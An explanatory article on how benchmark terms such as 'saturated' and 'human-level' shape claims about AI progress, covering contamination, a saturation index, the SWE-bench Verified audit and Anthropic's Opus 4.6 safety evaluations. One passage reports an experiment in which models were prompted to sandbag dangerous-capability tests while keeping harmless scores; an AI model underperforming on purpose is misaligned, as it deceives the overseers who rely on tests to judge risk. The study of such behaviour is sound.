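# How the words used in AI evaluation shape public and regulatory claims about AI progress

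## From a test score to a claim about ability

AI evaluation is the practice of testing AI systems to find out what they can do. Developers test a system and publish the results, journalists report them, and lawmakers draw on them when deciding which systems need extra safeguards. People in the field may call a test "saturated", a system "human-level" or an ability "emergent", or say a system has a "time horizon" of so many hours. Each term has a technical meaning that depends on how a particular test was run, and a broader ordinary meaning that most readers assume, so a claim can be true in the technical sense but unsupported in the ordinary one.

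Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. They can answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nobody can test such a model on everything people might ask it to do, so any general claim about its abilities goes beyond what the tests measured.

### How a benchmark works

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to the groove that land surveyors used as a fixed point for measuring heights. In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A typical example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Its builders set aside some of the problems for scoring, and these form the test set. The metric is the rule that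 turns answers into a number, called the score. GSM8K uses exact match, so an answer of 41 gets no credit when the correct answer is 42. A system that answers 450 of 500 questions correctly scores 90%.

A test score can misrepresent what people want to measure for three reasons. One is sampling error, which arises from the chance selection of test questions. A model that would solve 80% of all problems of a given type might get 17 out of 20 on one set and 14 on another.

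Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 easy programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. Eriksson and colleagues report that the model regularly solved problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none added later. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised the answers.

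Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifier was detecting the tube. When the researchers removed the images with drains from the data, performance fell by more than 20%.

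### One score, five statements

Suppose a developer gives a new model an imaginary 500-question multiple-choice science exam, and the model answers 460 questions correctly, or 92%. That one result can stand behind five sentences, in rising order of strength:

1. A score: "The model got 92% on this exam."
2. A comparison: "The model beats its nearest rival and most doctoral students."
3. An ability: "The model can reason about science at graduate level."
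4. A forecast: "The model will speed up laboratory research."
5. A risk: "The model could give a novice real help in making a chemical weapon."

A reported score of 92% on 500 questions is accurate as long as the answer key is correct and the scoring procedure ran as described. But Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists labelling mistakes among the known faults of benchmarks, and adds that a paraphrase or a change of names in an arithmetic problem can shift results drastically. If a reader takes 92% as the model's rate on questions of this sort in general, sampling error also matters. For a proportion *p* on *n* randomly drawn questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), here √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 89.6% to 94.4%.

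Comparing the two systems means assuming that both took the exam under the same conditions and that the gap is more than luck. Suppose the rival got 450 right, or 90%. If the two results came from separate random sets of questions, the margin of error on the two-point gap would be about 3.5 points, too large to tell which system was better. But because both took the same exam, a more sensitive test can use only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the new model alone got 25 right and the rival alone got 15, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time between equally good systems. If the split was 12 to 2, it would occur about 1% of the time. Both splits produce the same scores of 92% and 90%, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the difference is real.

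The comparison also assumes that both models had equal exposure to the test questions during training. If 200 of the questions had leaked into the new model's training data and it had reproduced all 200 answers, it would have answered only 260 of the other 300 correctly, or 87%, and the rival might well be the better system. A comparison with doctoral students also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test.

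Construct validity becomes the main issue when a claim is about ability. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which a test can measure directly (accuracy on textbook algebra questions), from a construct, an abstraction that it cannot (mathematical reasoning). Their main case is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, now lists GPQA's "Diamond" version under legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. But developers relied on GPQA for years, and the paper's reasoning also applies to its successors.

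High accuracy on GPQA is fair evidence that a system answers questions of that kind well, provided the questions cover the three subjects properly. The claim that a system can handle graduate-level science questions in any format needs evidence that GPQA scores correlate with other results, such as those on real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced the benchmark. A claim about general reasoning needs further evidence that the scores correlate with other tests of reasoning and don't simply reflect memory for facts. The same score can support a modest claim without supporting a broader one, so Salaudeen and colleagues do not dismiss GPQA. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

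Four of the same researchers wrote a version for officials, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), published by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). It reduces the method to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The guide demonstrates the method on GPQA and gives a shorter example from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A system solves a set of olympiad problems, and people conclude that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The researchers object that this ability also takes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), which are outside the scope of the problems. Their objection is to the inference, so the system may still have the ability, but new proofs that hold up under checking would be much better evidence of it than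 a contest score.

The forecast assumes that success on the exam carries over to the laboratory. Exam questions are well posed and have known answers, but a chemist has to decide which questions are worth asking and what to do when an experiment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about professional exams, remarking that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

A statement about risk depends on facts about people as well as about the model: who will have access, what they intend, whether they can get the materials, and whether safeguards will stop them. The reassuring claim that a model is too weak to help also assumes that the test brought out the model's best performance. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Both models did so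 while keeping up their scores on harmless tests. Because models can underperform in this way, known as sandbagging, a low score alone does not establish a low risk.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmark papers

Benchmark builders could supply many of these missing assumptions by defining the ability, reporting the uncertainty and arguing that the test fits. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often they do. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and automated screening with a small language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a 21-item questionnaire on the ability the benchmark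 was meant to measure, the tasks, the metric, and the claims the authors drew from the results.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four papers in ten had a definition that the field broadly accepts. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence for construct validity. Only 16.0% compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, the kind of calculation needed to tell 92% from 90% in the example above. Just 17.1% drew any of their questions at random, so for most benchmarks the textbook margin of error is a best case. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, to show why the choice of questions matters. Its setters pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result does not predict how well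 a model will handle large numbers.

These figures have limits. A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and average agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. More importantly, the reviewers recorded whether authors had argued for validity, and a test can be valid even if nobody has argued for it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, even though its authors did no error analysis and contamination has probably helped raise scores over time. They also ask for greater clarity when people use the results to make claims about "logical reasoning".

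*Measuring what matters* concludes that nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area, and offers authors a checklist. On the project's web page, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) summarise the paper by writing that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". That claim is much stronger than the codebook could establish, so critics of inflated claims evidently sometimes make them too.

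### Can any benchmark be general?

The classic objection to "general" benchmarks comes from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Raji, Bender and colleagues that predates the current generation of chatbots. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", then opens a last door marked "Everything Else", which leads outdoors.

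Raji and colleagues criticise claims based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. Researchers treated progress on these as progress in vision and language in general. Raji and colleagues reply that every dataset is finite and built for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The people who built these collections mostly used whatever tasks were available, without a theory of what seeing or understanding consists of. Raji and colleagues contrast this with the shared tests that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1980s. Those tests covered narrow practical jobs such as transcribing speech, so one could at least ask whether the test resembled the job. They don't dispute that ImageNet and GLUE are useful, but they deny that either can stand for a general ability.

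A poll of a thousand voters can represent a country when the pollster knows who counts as a voter, but nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language. Much of the disagreement is about whether there is a good enough substitute for that list. Kearns looks for one in psychology, where researchers combine many imperfect tests and estimate the trait that the results have in common. When others applied the standard statistical model from psychology to language models, the common factor was often little more than their size. Kearns's own version separates size from ability, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that extrapolates from trends in scale. The approach is promising, but it estimates abilities from the same benchmarks that are in dispute.

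The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks because they rank systems well, even when the scores mean little. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the standard complaints about gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, but thinks reliable rankings explain why benchmarks still drove the field's progress for decades. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely matches their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they retrained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures, however, did not carry over even between similar datasets.

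This strongly supports comparisons between models, and it suggests that "better than its rival" may hold in more settings than "92%". It gives much less support to claims about ability, because a ranking can be stable even when nobody knows what the scores measure. Hardt also doubts that rankings are still as stable for language models. Developers now train on much of the internet, so models are unequally prepared for a test, and a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile, since adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. When the best systems all score near the maximum, which is called saturation, a benchmark cannot rank them.

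Later work bears out the worry about preparation and offers a partial remedy. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings differed noticeably when the models were tested directly, but were much more similar when every model had first adapted to the task. Rankings of language models may therefore deserve the trust that Hardt places in the older ones, but only after this adaptation, which ordinary leaderboards leave out. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes Hardt's present view that benchmarking is fundamentally broken, but not beyond repair.

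### From laboratory to policy

Claims about a new model usually start in two documents that the developer publishes together: a system card, which describes the tests and safety decisions, and a much shorter announcement with the headline scores. Reporters and investors can quote the announcement without opening the card, and officials may see the result only in the press. Stanford HAI cites OpenAI's phrase "human-level performance" for GPT-4 on graduate exams and Anthropic's "graduate-level reasoning" for Claude, and warns that such claims already influence regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems. Hardt notes that chief executives quote to shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Eriksson and colleagues point out that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models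 count as posing a systemic risk.

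## Saturation: a test that no longer separates the best systems

Most benchmarks start out hard. Scores climb as models improve, and within a few months or years the leading models have similar scores near the maximum. People then call the benchmark "saturated", which may mean that models have solved the task, that models have matched people, or that the test can no longer rank the best models.

These three claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, human experts scored 81.2%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model passed them in late 2024 with 87.7%, and the top score rose another five points to 93% in 2025, so the test could still measure progress after models had overtaken the experts. On LiveBench, a general benchmark that is regularly updated with new questions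 to limit contamination, five leading models scored within about a point of each other at roughly 79%. The test could barely rank them, even though they were all well short of full marks.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of a benchmark's ability to rank the top models. A benchmark is saturated when those models' scores are statistically alike and close to its ceiling, the highest score that models can reach in practice. If the scores are alike but not yet close to the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. The models may have stopped improving, or the test may be too small or too noisy to show real differences, and a later advance can separate the scores again. In slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the original ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from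 a few samples. It regained its ability to rank models after a breakthrough in how developers build them.

The definition deliberately excludes human performance because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and models that all score above the human baseline may still differ from each other.

### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error one would expect in that gap. For a test of *n* questions on which those two models score *s*₁ and *s*₅, the calculation has four steps:

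1. Effective test size: *n*ₑ = *n*^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5.
2. Standard error of the gap: SE = √((*s*₁(1−*s*₁) + *s*₅(1−*s*₅)) / *n*ₑ).
3. Gap relative to error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
4. Saturation index: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the two scores are identical, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, *S* falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when *S* is at least 0.9, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01 and "very low" below 0.01.

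Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. With α at 0.5, the effective size is the square root of 400, or 20. The standard error is √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 20), about 0.103. Dividing the gap of 0.04 by the standard error gives an *R* of 0.39. *S* is then about 0.86, which is "high".

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary formula for sampling error, in which all 400 questions count. With the same models, questions and scores, the standard error shrinks to 0.023, *R* rises to 1.74, and *S* drops to about 0.05, which is "low".

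Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 as a compromise. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With α at 1, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated, and with α at 0, the size of the test would make no difference. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable way to keep a few huge tests from dominating a comparison, but it treats a 400-question test as if it had 20 questions.

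The table applies the formula to two imaginary tests and three real ones. For the real tests, the middle column shows the values Akhtar and colleagues published, and the outer columns are derived from their data.

| Test | Questions | Best and fifth-best scores | *S* at α = 0 | *S* at α = 0.5 | *S* at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, high scores | 400 | 90% and 86% | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
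| Imaginary, low scores | 400 | 22% and 20% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 99.2% and 98.2% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points apart, near 79% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points apart | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The second row shows a more basic problem. Five models that score between 20% and 22% get most of the questions wrong, yet their index is 0.98, higher than for the models at 86% to 90%. This test has stagnated under the definition. The index can't distinguish the two cases because it has no separate measure of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, so the top model is at the ceiling by assumption. They warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task, and they describe LiveBench, which gets 0.99, as a likely case of stagnation. Anyone using the index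 therefore also needs to check the raw scores.

The category names can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues count two scores as statistically alike when *R* is 1.96 or less, the usual 95% standard, but an *R* of 1.96 corresponds to a saturation index *S* of only 0.02. On Math-500 with α at 1, the top five scores are all above 98% and are statistically alike, with an *R* of 1.40, but *S* is 0.14, which is categorized as "low" saturation.

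The formula also treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, so a paired comparison might separate some models that the index does not.

### Sixty benchmarks

To see how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the 60 benchmarks in the final set, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

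The headline figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on α. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category. When they changed it to 0, 23.3% did. Most moved to a neighbouring category, and their order from least to most saturated stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. A higher α can only lower the index, so the count of 29 could not have risen with α at 1. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated. The count also includes stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench.

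Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to have a high saturation index. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had one, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a model that included all the recorded properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores bunch up because developers keep optimising for a fixed target, but say their data cannot establish the cause.

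Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula takes the number of questions into account. If the imaginary test with scores of 90% and 86% had 10,000 questions instead of 400, its index would fall from 0.86 to 0.47 with no change in the scores. This is reasonable, because a bigger test distinguishes models better, but the association is little evidence that large tests are better in any other way.

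Private test sets are a common defence against contamination, since models cannot train on unpublished questions. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit. In the slides, Akhtar and Reuel report "no protective effect", but the data support only the weaker claim that the study did not detect one.

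Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### Ceilings below 100%

The ceiling is often lower than 100% because the test has faults. If the answer key for a 100-question test has five errors, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have matched at least three of the wrong answers, either by luck or because they were in its training data.

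A few faulty questions can change the ranking once all the good models score near the ceiling. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) cites an earlier audit of GSM8K, a grade-school arithmetic benchmark, which found about 5% of the questions invalid. Correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared.

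Truong and colleagues then looked for a way to find such faults with less work. A model that does well on the whole test should usually do well on any sound question, so a question that strong models miss and weak models get right is suspicious. They ranked the questions in nine benchmarks this way and gave experts the 50 most suspicious from each. The experts found ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and grading errors. On one GSM8K problem, for example, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

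The AI Index reports these results as "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", with GSM8K the worst, but the figures are almost certainly counts out of the 50 questions that experts reviewed. Forty-two out of 50 is 84%, which is exactly the highest hit rate that Truong and colleagues report. The figures cannot be percentages of the 50 questions, because those would all be even numbers, and the AI Index chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. They cannot be error rates for whole benchmarks either, because the experts saw only the most suspicious questions. Forty-two questions are about 4% of GSM8K's 997.

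The share of faulty questions depends on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues included grading errors when they checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, and found about 30% invalid, nearly all because of the grader on the leaderboard they used.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how a hard benchmark can accumulate errors. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it to outlast existing academic tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Humanity's Last Exam* as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The later version in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), drops the word "final".

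Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, competing for a prize pool of $500,000. The organisers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and expert review cut them to 2,500. The filter made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor's answer was wrong and the models gave the right one, the filter marked the models wrong and let the question through.

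Reviewers could have caught these cases but missed many. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. The audit found that published research contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers in full. The exam's builders later checked a health-related subset themselves and put the rate at about 18%. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the exam. If either rate holds across those subjects, wrong answer keys there would lower a perfect model's score by about three to five points. The loss in other subjects is unknown.

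### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task gives the model a description of a fault in an open-source Python project and the code from before the fault was repaired. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. Its scores became standard in launch announcements.

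In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

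Just over a third of the audited tasks had tests so narrow that they rejected working fixes over details missing from the task description. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% of tasks had tests that were too wide and checked for things the description didn't include. In one case, the tests covered three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one.

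The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark's 500 tasks. If all 82 are impossible without inside knowledge, an honest solver could score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

Some models' training did include information about the tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible, and for one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes.

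Faulty tests lowered the scores, while leaked answers raised them. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Its score is 80%, close to the apparent ceiling of 84%. But it has solved only 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, and has 49 left. The score alone therefore doesn't show how close a model is to running out of solvable tasks. This is why OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected real gains in programming ability. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

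### "Saturated" and "close to 100%" in reports and the press

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Sawers (2026) covered it on the blog of the software company Tessl, under the headline *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. The headline is defensible if "saturate" means that a test no longer gives useful information about the best models. But many readers would take it to mean that models had mastered the programming tasks, when OpenAI's reasons for moving on were faulty tests and leaked answers.

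The January 2026 Nature paper on Humanity's Last Exam describes older benchmarks as saturated because models score above 90% on them. Its example is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level questions. The argument that the field needs a harder test depends on MMLU no longer being able to separate models, and high scores alone do not show this. On a test that large, the gap between 91% and 92% is about three standard errors, so chance would rarely produce it. Incorrect answer keys and contamination are better reasons to distrust small differences in MMLU scores.

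The AI Index, published in April 2026, defines saturation as scores so high that a test can no longer distinguish between models. But in its first highlight, it reports that models gained 30 points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, and then states that "Evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The best score on that exam was then 38.3%, and the top five models were more than 11 points apart in the data of Akhtar and colleagues. Scores were rising very fast, but the exam was not saturated in any of the three senses.

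The same chapter says that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The start of the section explains that these are percentages of the human baseline, so the claim is that models had nearly matched people. The best raw score reported later in the chapter is about 76.8%. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reported that performance on the benchmark had gone from 60 to nearly 100 percent. Without the explanation, those figures read as a claim that models could complete almost every task.

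People can also make the opposite mistake of taking "saturated" to mean that a benchmark was worthless or that AI has stopped improving. Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral in itself. If the best models have reached the true ceiling of a valid test, they can do the task reliably, which is real progress. GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues judged generally valid, is a plausible case, since leading models now get nearly all of its problems right. Scores that level off near the ceiling don't show whether models are still improving, because the test has no harder questions to measure further gains.

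For governance, Akhtar and Reuel worry most about benchmarks that are saturated and have known validity problems. Officials may conclude from the high scores that the question of what the models can do is settled.

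## Saturated safety tests and the phrase "cannot rule out"

Developers also test models to show that they are too weak to be dangerous, which works only if the models fail the tests. Once models start to pass, developers can no longer make this argument and have to find another. A high score that developers cite as progress in a product announcement can therefore leave them with less evidence of safety for their safety report.

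### How a rule-out test works

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or legal duties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes two kinds of test for such thresholds. A rule-out test is easy enough that any model above the threshold should pass it, so a model that fails must be below it. A rule-in test is harder, and passing it is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. On a set of tasks about obtaining and building a virus, for example, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out a dangerous level of ability and a score above 80% as a sign of it. Scores in between call for more testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision based on all the evidence, not on a rule-in pass alone.

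Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is above a threshold, and that a model above it would pass a rule-out test 98% of the time. When the test is new, only 5% of models below the threshold pass, and a failure cuts the chance from 10% to about 0.2%. A year later, models have become much better at such tasks, and 90% of those below the threshold pass. A pass now raises the chance only from 10% to about 11%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it and needs other evidence to be confident that the model is below the threshold.

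Anthropic calls a test of this kind saturated when models score above its rule-out mark, because the result can then no longer rule out the capability being tested. The test may still rank models well. On a suite of small AI research projects, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 against a rule-out mark of 0.60, and better models have plenty of room to score higher. Anthropic nevertheless describes its task-based rule-out tests for AI research, including this suite, as saturated.

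### What the Opus 4.6 tests could no longer show

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model crosses the policy's AI R&D-4 threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It crosses CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) if it can substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The table shows some of the test results.

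| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level computer code | 100 times faster | Mean above 100; best run 190, or 427 with experimental tools |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex checks | 65.8% |
| Small AI research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
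| Hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 |
| Computational biology | Lower mark on each of six tasks | Passed all six |
| Virus protocols by experts using the model | Under 1.8 critical errors | 6.6 |
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | None | About 100%, with 30 attempts per puzzle |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests of AI research "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the higher level of autonomy, and said it would probably drop them. Opus 4.6 still fell below some thresholds, including the one for the compiler. On the code-optimization test, the result depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the best run fell well short of a 300-fold speed-up, which Anthropic estimates would take an expert about 40 hours. With an experimental scaffold, the same model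 went well past it. A model may therefore fail a test only because the testers have not yet found the best setup.

Opus 4.6 also scored just below the cutoff on the hard SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic uses these tasks to test for a lower autonomy threshold, whose requirements it already meets. OpenAI's audit that same month found faulty tests in many of the benchmark's difficult tasks. If some of those faults affect Anthropic's 45 tasks, they may partly explain why the model fell short. Faulty tasks are especially harmful when a test is meant to rule out a capability, because they can make a capable model look safe.

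In biology, Anthropic's automated tests for CBRN-4 were also largely saturated, so the company relied on trials with people and on experts who probed the model for dangerous help. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for a group using the earlier Opus 4.5. The group using the newer model had three days and the earlier group had four, so the higher error count may not mean the newer model was less helpful.

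In earlier rounds of this trial, Anthropic would have treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to the obstacles people face when they turn a protocol into physical work. The average with Opus 4.6 did not fall below either threshold, so the change did not affect this decision, but a future model will have to help participants much more before its result counts as a warning.

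Although the policy has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and that the company could no longer use them to track progress. The tests may well have been too easy to reveal new dangers, but Anthropic's description is too strong. The model scored 66% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in real software, and left two of 18 cryptography challenges unsolved. Anthropic also reported that the model failed at many of the hardest tasks.

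### The survey of 16 staff

With most of the automated tests saturated, Anthropic based its AI research decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

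Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, it wrote that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could reach the threshold.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, identifies the survey's answer options as a significant problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low", but sixteen such answers could not show that.

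METR also thought the survey might have encouraged low answers. The survey opened by telling staff that their responses would help rule the higher safety level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had read only summaries of those conversations.

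One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR's broadest objection is that even a perfect survey ruling out full automation would not rule out the danger. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

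METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely for reasons outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the survey could not establish it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this criticism and did not.

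### From thresholds to overall risk

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The system card had evaluated whether one model crossed set thresholds. The risk report covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and assesses their abilities together with the company's safeguards. It rates four dangers in words, such as "very low" for automated research and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

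This approach makes sense when the tests no longer give clear answers, and a model's danger does depend on its safeguards. But outsiders have no definition to check "very low" against, as they do for a claim about a threshold.

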